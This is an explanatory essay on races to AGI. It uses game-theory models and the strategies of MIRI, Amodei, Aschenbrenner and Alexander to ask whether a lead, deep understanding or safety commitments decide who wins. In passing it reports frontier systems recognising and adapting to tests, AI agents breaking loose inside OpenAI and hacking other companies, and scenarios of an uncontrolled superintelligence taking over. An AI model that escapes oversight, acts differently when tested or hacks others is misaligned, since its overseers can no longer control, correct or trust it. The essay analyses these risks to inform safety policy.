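# Race dynamics in AGI development: how leads, safety commitments and understanding affect who wins

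## What does it mean to win a race to AGI?

A race to AGI is a competition to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The competitors are developers, meaning companies, state projects and any other teams that build frontier AI (AI at the limit of what current systems can do). Most of the appeal of being first comes from what people expect AGI to do. A system capable of nearly any mental work could take on much of the economy's labour and speed up science, including weapons research. It could also do the research that produces better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think this process could lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence, an AI system much better than the best humans at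 nearly all cognitive work.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define an actor as racing if its main motive in decisions about frontier AI is to reach AGI before others do. Competing over AI is therefore not enough to count as racing to AGI. A company that wants to sell the best coding assistant may or may not be racing in this sense, and outsiders will often find it hard to tell.

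In December 2026, American companies lead the field. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the front as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building their own models. China has dozens of capable developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance. The US president, Donald Trump, proclaims that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote this line, then judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. According to Gul, China cares more about practical uses and about spreading AI through its economy.

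### Four senses of winning

In the simplest sense, winning means developing AGI before anyone else, though it may be hard to name the date when that happens. Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the space race had a flag on the Moon, while AI has no such moment, only a growing set of abilities. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) also described the contest as lacking a clear prize and a finish line. Two companies could sincerely announce AGI in the same month, based on different tests.

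Even if everyone agreed on what counts as AGI, the first to build it might gain little. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* supposes that the United States has a head start of a year or two over China, and argues that enthusiasts for racing never say what it would do with that time. It might hack the rival projects, ask the United Nations to approve air strikes, or enjoy fast growth until the Chinese systems arrive.

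A company may care more about winning customers, revenue and the investment that follows. Reaching AGI first helps with this only if the customers stay. Arbel and Tokson doubt that they would, because AI products show few network effects (where a product gets more useful as more people use it) and because users increasingly switch between models based on cost and convenience. They concede that both sides have strong arguments and that a lasting commercial advantage could still emerge.

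States tend to have something larger in mind, which is power that rivals cannot undo. This is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the contest is a race only because such an advantage would end it. They say a race needs an end point, which is why people don't speak of a GDP race, and they see no other candidate. According to Arbel and Tokson, a lasting military victory would mean conquering the rival, permanently destroying its ability to do AI research, or keeping it subordinate with a credible threat of annihilation. Few politicians who talk about winning the race say they mean any of this.

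In the last sense, winning means being the first to build an AGI that does what its makers want. Ensuring this is called alignment, and a developer could reach AGI without having solved it. Rendall and colleagues note that at most one side can win an AI race between states, and that a superintelligence that escapes human control might itself end up dominant. Every competitor can therefore lose, including the one that reaches AGI first. Winning in this sense also doesn't guarantee a good result for anyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the misuse of a perfectly obedient AGI, by whoever controls it, among the catastrophic risks.

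A developer can easily win in one sense and lose in another. Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small lab, used the design to overtake Google in generative AI, as Arbel and Tokson recount. Google had arrived first at the idea that mattered, and a competitor took the early commercial lead with it. (The loss was not permanent: Google is one of the three companies that Gul places at the frontier now.)

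### Lead, understanding and safety commitment

Three things about a developer might determine how it fares. The first is its lead, which is how far it is ahead of the next developer, the follower. People usually measure a lead in months. If the follower needs six months of work to match what the leader has today, the lead is six months. Other ways of measuring a lead often give different results.

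Benchmark scores, the results of standard tests, are the easiest measure of a lead to look up, but Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* observes that benchmark leads flip monthly and confer no durable advantage. Computing power changes more slowly, and spending is a rough guide to it. An Asia Times commentary puts the yearly AI capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at roughly $650 billion, against about $53 billion over three years for Alibaba. Even so, a second Asia Times piece finds that Chinese models have narrowed the performance gap dramatically.

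It is also unclear whether either of the two leading American companies is ahead of the other. In late November 2026, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gave their models the same score, 174. Anthropic led in annualized revenue, with $81 billion to OpenAI's roughly $70 billion, and in spending commitments for computing, with $895 billion to $750 billion. OpenAI had a slightly higher valuation. Whether either company leads therefore depends on the measure, and spending commitments are promises to buy computing power, some of which will arrive years from now.

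A single discovery can also change how well a given measure shows who is ahead. Arbel and Tokson argue that much of the American lead over China once rested on chips, data and capital. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked at scale, and four months later DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own. The United States still had its advantage in chips, but that advantage had become a less reliable measure of who was ahead.

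Research speed may be the most important measure, and it is the hardest to observe from outside. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. Suppose a leader is six months of work ahead and its own systems then double its research speed, while the follower's speed stays the same. Six months later, the follower has reached the leader's starting point, but the leader is now a year of the follower's work ahead. Benchmark results from the first day would not have shown that the lead was about to double.

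Understanding is a developer's ability to say how its system reaches its outputs and why it will behave as intended. A company can lack this understanding of a system it built, because engineers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line; training shapes it. Rendall and colleagues describe the difficulty with one central method, reinforcement learning. It rewards a system for doing what the trainer wants, but why the system does so remains largely unknown, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. More testing is of limited help, since frontier systems can often recognise a test and sometimes adapt to it. These limits explain the interest in examining what happens inside a system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists how well a developer can see what a model "is actually doing" among the factors that determine whether people lose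 control of it.

A safety commitment is a public or binding promise to slow, test, withhold or stop under stated conditions, even if this puts the developer at a competitive disadvantage. Private caution does not count. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic, without waiting for its rivals, to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to the company much like an employee's. This was part of a wider aim he calls pacing, which means slowing capability progress, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic promised two months later to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

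Other promises are harder to classify, such as the voluntary accord on AI that the leaders of six large American technology companies signed at the end of September (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Such a promise would commit a company to very little in the sense used here.

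### Two developers and a shortcut

A small example with invented numbers shows why a developer that wants to be careful would still need to make promises. The example relies on two ideas that recur in the literature on races.

The first is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a careful developer has a hazard rate of 0.5% a month and needs 20 months to reach AGI, its chance of getting there without a disaster is 0.995^20, or about 90%. If a developer that skips tests gets there in 10 months at 2% a month, its chance is 0.98^10, or about 82%. Had skipping tests only doubled the monthly rate, to 1%, while halving the time, the total risk would have been almost the same as the careful developer's. Whether haste raises the total risk therefore depends on how steeply the hazard rate rises with speed, which nobody knows for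 real AI development.

Suppose two such developers, A and B, start level. The race ends when one of them reaches AGI, a coin toss settles ties, and a disaster at either developer ruins both. Winning safely is worth 100 points and losing is worth nothing. The developers' expected scores are as follows.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 41, B 41 | A 0, B 78 |
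| **A cuts corners** | A 78, B 0 | A 33, B 33 |

The second idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own. If both developers are careful, A can go from 41 to 78 by cutting corners, so that pair of choices is not an equilibrium. If only A cuts corners, B can go from 0 to 33 by doing the same. If both cut corners, either one would fall from 33 to 0 by becoming careful alone, so this is an equilibrium, and it is the only one in the table. Both developers are worse off there than if both had been careful, and the chance of a disaster is 33% instead of 18%.

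Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say supporters of racing rank the outcomes the same way, but they dispute that ranking. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026), Connor Martin judges that the leading American companies see a slowdown in much the same way, with none wanting to slow down alone without some assurance that the others will not exploit it.

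In the table above, though, A does better by cutting corners whatever B does, so assurance would not help. A milder version is probably closer to what the companies describe. Suppose that A and B have promised each other to be careful, and that a penalty for being the only one to break the promise reduces the 78 to 35. Mutual care is now an equilibrium, since A would lose 6 points by cheating, but mutual corner-cutting is still one too. If A thinks there is a chance p that B will cheat, A's expected payoff is 41 × (1 − p) from being careful and 35 × (1 − p) + 33 × p from cutting corners. Cutting corners has the higher payoff once p passes about 15%. A then cuts corners because B might, and B does the same by the same reasoning. Outside evaluators could lower p, and Amodei values them for this reason, as a way to verify that a company is keeping its pacing commitments.

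The example depends heavily on some of its assumptions. It assumes that the loser gets nothing. If each developer valued the other's safe AGI at more than nine tenths of its own, mutual care would be stable even in the first table, which has no penalty. The example also ends when AGI is built, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect some of the dangers to persist long afterwards.

It also leaves out any differences between the developers. With a head start of more than ten months, A can stay careful and still finish before a reckless B. If A understands its systems better, its hazard rate may fall, though the research needed for that could slow it down. If A is bound by a safety commitment that B does not share, A may end up in the box with the zero, unless the commitment leads B to be careful too. This leaves open whether the lead, the understanding or the commitment decides the outcome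 of a real race, and whether the answer changes when winning means gaining the commercial prize, lasting power, or a system that does what its makers want, rather than finishing first.

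## Who says a lead plus deep understanding wins, and what does the claim assume?

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a detailed account of how AGI might turn out well, in which a careful project has a large lead and understands its own system in depth. As MIRI (2024) recounts in a strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment.

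### Reasoning backwards from a good future

MIRI (2017) set out the strategy in eight steps on a fundraising page, and Rob Bensinger, who worked there, quoted them in a 2022 online discussion. The method is to pick a desired outcome, ask how it would most likely come about, and repeat the question for each answer until reaching something people can do today.

The argument starts from the goal of a long-run future that is good for all sentient beings. MIRI thought that nobody could yet say much about what that future would look like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one vision of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity would therefore need a stable period to work things out, which it cannot have while somebody might destroy the world as soon as they learn to build AGI. MIRI calls this period of danger the acute risk period, and something has to end it before the stable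 period can begin.

MIRI expected this to require a new technology, and expected AGI to arrive before any other means of developing one. The AGI would be "task-directed", carrying out only the few science and engineering tasks needed to end the danger. It would also be a "minimal aligned AGI", meaning an aligned system with no more ability than those tasks require. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Bensinger wrote that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and also limit its abilities, because each extra ability has to be aligned and adds another way to fail. He was correcting readers who had taken the idea of a minimal aligned AGI as permission to do the minimum of alignment work.

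MIRI lists two things, labeled 7a and 7b, that would explain how such a system came to exist. The first is that an "operationally adequate" project (roughly, one that is trustworthy, secretive and serious about alignment) has a technological lead large enough for it to spend a substantial amount of time on safety.

The other is a "strong white-boxed system understanding". Developers who have it know which problems each part of their system is working on and how the parts interact. They can account for all of the system's AGI-level computation, much as a security professional can explain why a program has no unforeseen vulnerabilities. They can state and check every assumption behind that account, and they refuse any modification that would leave them unable to give it.

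The eighth step, which comes earliest in time, requires leading researchers to steer the field towards designs that are relatively easy to understand and align. MIRI did not expect that most approaches could be aligned after the fact "without long, multi-year delays".

### The six dimensions of an adequate project

A month before the fundraiser, Yudkowsky had described an adequate project in an informal reply to an AI researcher, which MIRI released five years later as the post *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). The post grades projects on each dimension as "token", "improving", "adequate" or "excellent", from lowest to highest. An adequate project would look like this.

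| Dimension | What an adequate project has |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | The whole command structure, including the board, knows how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board accepts that technical leaders may stand ready to erase the system. |
| Research closure | Everyone agrees to keep the work secret, and people see only what they need. |
| Strong operational security | A major government could not steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort. |
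| Common good commitment | The project aims at humanity's long-run good and, in the short run, puts avoiding harm ahead of its own bright ideas. |
| Alignment mindset | The technical lead can invent deep new alignment measures and has almost unlimited authority to impose them. |
| Requisite resources | The project can get things done two years before anyone else. |

The post's summary sets the required lead at a year or more over less cautious competitors, but under its grades a one-year lead only counts as "improving", and an adequate project needs two years.

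Yudkowsky arrives at a year because the careful developer would probably have to spend at least that long with an AGI that it could not yet align well enough for its task. Throughout that year, anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards, favour capability over transparency, and destroy the world, so he treats a leak of the code as fatal. A leak of the main ideas would be nearly as bad, since a rival could then build an unaligned AGI with perhaps a tenth of the labour. A two-year lead gives little protection if a follower can catch up with so little work, which is why secrecy and security are two of the six dimensions.

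MIRI's list includes understanding under alignment mindset rather than as a separate dimension, where an adequate project knows that "capability often trades off against transparency". A developer that insists on understanding its system may therefore have to accept a weaker one or take longer to build a strong one, which is workable only if no competitor is close behind.

### Necessary is not sufficient

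MIRI writes that "If we condition on good long-run outcomes", the most plausible explanation is a project with a large lead and deep understanding. This is easily misread as a claim that such a project will probably win, which MIRI did not make. Bensinger described the eight steps as what MIRI would be "least surprised to see happen in the world, conditional on good outcomes". They were neither a forecast nor the organisation's own plan, as at least two readers had thought.

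MIRI's claim is much closer to saying that we would probably need its two conditions for a good outcome than to saying that they would probably be enough. MIRI did not call them strictly necessary. In a footnote, it allowed for less likely paths to a good outcome and thought some of them worth resources.

A project with both a lead and deep understanding can be present in most good outcomes and still be unlikely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 equally likely futures and AGI turns out well in 20 of them. Such a project exists in 150 futures, including 15 of the 20 good ones. Someone looking back from a good outcome would be right to credit the project, but at its launch they should have expected only a 10% chance of success (15 in 150). The project is still well worth having, because without one AGI turns out well in only 5 of 850 futures, or about 0.6%.

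Yudkowsky's own hopes were modest. In 2017 he saw DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the obvious candidate for an adequate lead. If it also gained the secrecy, security, alignment mindset and command that he thought it lacked, he guessed that it "might be possible to save the Earth". In the 2022 discussion, Bensinger considered an AGI that could safely carry out one bounded task, such as putting two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level on a plate. If people knew how to align a system that well, he thought, humanity would have "double-digit odds" of surviving and flourishing. That could mean 15% or 85%, and the estimate assumes the hardest part is already solved.

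MIRI was also concerned with only one kind of winning, which is getting an AGI that does what its makers want and then using it to make the world safe. If winning just means being first, a big lead helps almost by definition, while deep understanding may or may not help.

### Six assumptions

To get from MIRI's explanation to a forecast that the careful leader wins, at least six things have to be true.

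1. The lead exists and lasts. A careful developer has to get well ahead and still be ahead when the work becomes dangerous. In 2017 MIRI believed that no existing project met all its conditions.
2. The developer can spend the lead on safety. Its board, investors and government must put up with a delay while competitors catch up. Yudkowsky's demands on the command structure are partly meant to secure this.
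3. Understanding is attainable in time. It has to come within the months or years that the lead provides, and for the kind of system that the developer has actually built.
4. Gaining the understanding does not cost the lead. If readable designs are much weaker or slower to build, a follower with an unreadable one will overtake. Yudkowsky describes one project that could choose transparency every time and take ten extra years over alignment, but it is a single global project without competitors, and he labels it "unrealistic".
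5. Arriving first ends the danger. Otherwise a careless follower builds its own AGI a few months later, and the leader's care has only postponed the disaster.
6. Rivals neither steal the work nor sabotage it.

The fifth assumption requires much more than a finished system. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, very few actors would have AGI for three months to two years. Within that time, one of them would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. His stock example is a swarm of tiny machines that melts all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI systems. He says this is a stand-in for something easier to align, not what he would actually do. He thought the first AGI would be too limited to defend against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to keep watching other projects afterward and keep a veto over them.

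Mitchell Porter, a commenter on the post, objected that this amounts to taking over the world. He doubted that any small group could hold such power stably, given the temptation to use it for other ends. Bensinger thought the phrase "taking over the world" was misleading, because in this case everyone dies if nobody acts, but he conceded that the risks and moral hazards were serious. His main answer was that he had not heard a plausible alternative. The lack of an alternative may be a good reason to look for a way to make the plan work, but it does not make the assumption more likely to be true. Other governments might well treat the attempt as an attack.

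### How quickly six assumptions shrink the odds

If each of the six assumptions has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is only 26%. Lower probabilities would make it much smaller. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Assumption | Chance on its own | Chance if all those above it are true |
|---|---|---|
| The lead exists and lasts | 60% | 60% |
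| The lead can be spent on safety | 50% | 70% |
| Understanding comes in time | 40% | 60% |
| Understanding does not cost the lead | 60% | 80% |
| Arriving first ends the danger | 50% | 60% |
| There is no theft or sabotage | 70% | 60% |
| **All six** | **2.5%** | **7.3%** |

Multiplying the middle column gives the right answer only if the assumptions are independent, which is hard to believe. A developer with a long lead will find it easier to slow down and will have more time for research, so some of the later assumptions should be more likely if the earlier ones are true. The last assumption might be less likely, because a developer that is far ahead has more worth stealing. The right-hand column accounts for both effects and gives a result nearly three times as high.

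Even then, 7.3% is the chance of this one path. The total chance of a good outcome would be higher, because alignment might prove easy enough for a developer with no lead, or governments might agree to stop. Nobody has good estimates for most of the six factors, so the calculation cannot refute the claim. It does show that anyone fairly confident that the careful leader wins must either be very confident about each factor or think the factors are strongly correlated.

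### Later versions ask less of understanding

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an argument of this kind about states. His leader is an alliance of democracies under the United States, and the follower is China. With what he calls a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years, the alliance could slow down for, say, six months at a critical moment, or move a large share of its computing power to alignment research. With a lead of two months, he thinks, it would have no margin for safety. He expects any early treaty to be unstable, since a few months' advantage might be decisive. But once an American victory was clear, the United States could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

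Aschenbrenner's argument depends heavily on the lead. He also worried a great deal about theft, because he thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal their main algorithms, or even a finished AGI. But his account requires nothing as demanding as MIRI's white-boxed understanding. It assumes that some extra months of work, with more computing power, would provide enough safety. He may be right, but MIRI doubted this point most, and a longer lead is not in itself a reason to believe it.

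Amodei of Anthropic comes closer to MIRI's pairing in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model, and Amodei compares the tool he hopes for to an MRI scan that could reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. He calls it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work. He argues that democracies with a clear lead could use part of it to develop interpretability further before building truly powerful AI. He thinks well-enforced controls on chip exports to China could provide a one- or two-year lead, and that even this might determine whether the scan essentially works in time.

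In 2025, Amodei expected powerful AI as soon as 2026 or 2027 and said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years. If the scan took five years, it would arrive in 2030, a year after a developer that reached powerful AI in 2027 had used up a two-year lead waiting for it. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested using only perhaps six months of a two-year lead. Anthropic did have a nearer goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, and Amodei stresses that partial progress also helps. The argument therefore depends on partial tools being good enough, or on the research going faster than he bet.

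Amodei also doubted that a leader could use its lead to slow down. In a footnote to the essay, he was "quite skeptical" that companies could slow down to address risk, even within democratic countries, because so much money is at stake. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. In the interview he was more hopeful about companies in the West, because one law can bind all of them. No such law binds the United States and China, so there he relied on the lead, though he admitted this might be futile.

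By 2026 Amodei wanted more than a lead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that transparency laws and export controls "are not enough", though they had once felt like all that was possible. He asks for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models and for the government to have the power to block those that present unacceptable risks. If all domestic competitors have to pass the same tests, a company needs less of a lead over them to be careful. Foreign competitors would not have to pass them, so this solves only part of the problem.

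In the newest version, several companies share the lead. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) prefers a long pause but considers what to do if the world fails to agree on one. Under what he calls Plan C, the leading companies that take alignment seriously would stop together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research, with help from AI systems on the brink of superintelligence. Just before a less careful competitor could beat them, they would release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned. He calls the plan dangerous and defends it as a fallback.

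Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C works in practice much like an openly nationalist call to get ahead. In both cases, people who think of themselves as the good guys speed up so that they will have room to be good later. Alexander's plan works better the further ahead the careful companies are, and he lists a larger lead among the things that would help it. A company could therefore cite Plan C as a reason to go faster now, though Alexander could answer that using a lead you already have is different from racing to get one. Outsiders would have to trust the company to stop when the time comes. Yudkowsky's list required such trust through its demands on command and commitment. Alexander's plan also needs companies that will really use up their lead, and nobody can fully test that in advance.

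### Why Yudkowsky and Soares stopped caring who is ahead

Yudkowsky now rejects the conclusion that people often draw from his old strategy, as does Nate Soares, who led MIRI when it published the strategy in 2017. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, an online supplement to their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they flatly reject the idea that the good guys should make sure they have the lead. They argue that current methods do not produce AI systems that do what their operators intend, and that engineers lack the scientific understanding to fix this. They conclude that everyone dies no matter who wins the race to superintelligence or how good the winner's intentions are.

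They compare today's AI engineers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl, who neglected the safety manuals for a reactor that scientists understood in theory. They think nobody could write such a manual for a current AI system, because nobody comprehensively understands what goes on inside it.

MIRI's researchers stopped assuming that deep understanding was attainable in time. MIRI began a new push in alignment research in 2017, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Bensinger explained in 2022 that the work was still producing results, but too slowly given how soon they expected AGI. By its 2024 strategy update, MIRI thought it very unlikely that the alignment field as a whole would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger,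 Soares, Yudkowsky and three others write that they expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field’s current technical understanding or methods".

The problem began when the field did not choose designs that people can understand, which was the eighth step of the 2017 strategy. Amodei is far more hopeful about the outcome, but he agrees that developers do not yet understand the systems they train.

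Without this assumption, a lead loses most of its value. If the chance that understanding comes in time is cut from 60% to 1% in the right-hand column of the invented figures above, the chance that all six assumptions are true falls from 7.3% to about 0.12%. Making the lead certain, rather than 60% likely, would raise this only to 0.2%. Yudkowsky and Soares may well think the time needed is longer than any realistic lead. According to a note in the 2024 update, both believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment with its current cognitive ability. They would first enhance human intelligence, for instance by uploading human minds to computers, and then let smarter people solve the problem.

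Their view also changed for a more hopeful reason. MIRI had long seen how hard it would be to get an international halt, and until recently it put more hope in a technical solution, despite little progress. The release of ChatGPT led policymakers and the public to take the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected, so a halt began to look less unlikely just as a technical solution looked less promising. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspend frontier AI research internationally. It wants the halt to last until people understand the problem far better and can keep such systems out of careless hands. The halt would provide the time that the old strategy expected to get from the leader's head start.

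Others are less sure that the understanding is out of reach. One reader of the 2024 update argued that only about ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and that science sometimes advances suddenly once someone finds the right concepts. The reader thought a solution was possible within ten years, perhaps much sooner. But a developer with a two-year lead can't count on having ten years, so even this more hopeful view supports buying time at least as much as getting ahead.

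The events of 2026 have given Yudkowsky and Soares more evidence for their view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI was among the leading developers but did not have its own systems under control. This is good evidence that a developer can be ahead without the understanding that MIRI asked for, but weaker evidence that no developer could gain that understanding in time.

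"It doesn't matter who wins" is also a stronger claim than their argument needs. The supplement gives AI researchers "almost no chance of success", but that small chance can still differ between developers. If a careful leader had a 3% chance of building a superintelligence safely and a careless one had 0.1%, it would matter a good deal which of them got there first, at least if nothing could stop both. Yudkowsky and Soares think that governments can stop both, and that it might not even be very hard. Their case against racing for the lead therefore depends on their judgements that understanding will come too late for any leader and that a halt is achievable. Alexander also prefers a halt, but keeps Plan C in reserve because he is less sure that anyone will get one.

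## Does a bigger lead make a developer more careful?

Every version of the claim depends on the leader giving up part of its advantage for safety. Yudkowsky wanted an unusual board and command structure to ensure this, and Amodei doubted that companies could do it at all. Game theorists assume instead that the leader is self-interested and takes precautions only when they benefit it. In their simplest model, a bigger lead makes the leader more careful. In later models, the effect depends on how hostile the developers are to each other and whether the follower can still win.

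### Lead divided by enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams racing to build the first AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses its safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one.

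A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins safely if its enmity is 0, and finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Going from no safety to complete safety always lowers a developer's score by one point, so leads can be measured against that difference. If complete safety would take a developer ten months, a lead of 0.3 is a lead of three months. Skipping precautions is the main way to win when µ is small, because the developers are so alike, but ability usually decides the race when µ is large.

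Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e) instead. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

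s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader sets its safety to its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), or to 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1, because this is the highest level that doesn't tempt the follower to overtake. The top team always wins.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, so it wins the race and then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Halving the enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead, so at an enmity of 0.5 the same lead gives a safety of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 1, the leader spends exactly its lead on safety, much as companies would under Alexander's Plan C. At lower enmities it can spend more than its lead, because the follower would rather see a fairly safe rival win than gamble on a much less safe AI of its own.

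The leader in this model wants to avoid a disaster regardless of the size of its lead, and a bigger lead only lets it take more precautions without falling behind.

The leading team usually can't be very careful without risking a loss, because its lead is small. With two teams and a µ of 1, the average lead is a third of a point, and about half of all races have a lead of less than 0.3. With five teams, the average gap between the top two shrinks to a sixth of a point. At an enmity of 1, the smaller gap raises the chance of a disaster from 67% to 83%.

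### Why knowing more can raise the risk

So far, the teams have been able to see who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also consider a race in which each team knows only its own capability, and another in which teams don't know even their own. They thought the second case was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Their formulas give these chances of a disaster for two teams at an enmity of 1:

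| What each team knows | µ = 1 | µ = 2 | µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 33% | 1.3% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 9.7% |

A team that knows nothing has to assume it has an even chance of winning. If it cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and at this enmity winning is worth s more than losing. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss are equal when s/µ = 1/2, so each team chooses a safety level of µ/2. That is 0.5 when µ is 1, and complete safety when µ is 2.

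In this example, a team that knows its own capability, x, chooses a safety of x/2, up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams know they are weak, so they take more risk. The stronger of the two teams wins. When µ is 1, the winner's average capability is two thirds, so its average safety is one third.

If both capabilities are public, the winner's safety equals its lead. When µ is 1, the average lead is also one third, so the two risks are the same in that column. The risks diverge as µ grows because some teams get leads above 1, and the excess doesn't make them any safer.

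The ratio between the two risks grows with µ, and at a µ of 10 public capabilities are about seven times as dangerous as private ones. If capabilities are private, excellent teams mostly take care, and the risk is high only when the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. The chance of this falls as 1/µ². If capabilities are public, even two excellent teams will cut corners when they know they are level, so the risk is high whenever the race is close. The chance of a close race falls only as 1/µ.

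When µ is 1, a team with a capability of 0.9 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.45, whatever the rival's capability. If it can see that the rival's capability is 0.1, it chooses 0.8, but if it sees that the rival's is 0.85, it chooses 0.05. Knowing the rival's capability therefore makes a clear leader safer but a narrow leader far more dangerous. So a bigger lead makes a developer more careful only if the developer can tell how far ahead it is. Developers of frontier AI often can't, because research speed is hard to see from outside.

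In the model, total ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives, but if enmity and µ are both low, the risk can be lower when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, for example, the risk is 42% if both teams' capabilities are public and 56% if they are private. The claim in the paper's abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other is therefore too simple, even within the model.

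The result also concerns knowledge of capabilities, not of precautions. An outside evaluator can confirm that a company is keeping its safety promises without telling a rival that it is two weeks behind. The result may not carry over to races in which developers adjust their speed as they go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to stick to a slower pace.

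### What the 2013 model leaves out

MIRI's second condition, deep understanding, does not appear in the model. Safety slows every team equally, and no team knows better than another what its system will do. To see how understanding could matter, suppose the leader understands its system so well that each unit of safety slows it half as much as it slows the follower. At an enmity of 1, the same reasoning then gives the leader a safety of twice its lead, so a lead of 0.3 allows a safety of 0.6. Halving the slowdown therefore raises safety as much as doubling the lead would. This assumes, though, that the leader gains its understanding without losing any of its lead. A developer that used up its lead to gain that understanding would be no better off.

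Leads in the model also never change. Chance sets each team's capability once and the teams choose their safety levels once, so no team can fall behind partway through and cut safety in a panic. Because the teams choose at the same time, a leader can't publicly commit to full safety before the follower chooses.

Finally, in the model, the developer with the highest score always wins. The follower puts pressure on the leader but never builds anything, so its recklessness harms nobody. This is probably the most misleading simplification for judging whether a lead makes the whole race safer, because a desperate follower may add more risk than a relaxed leader removes.

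### Followers that can still win

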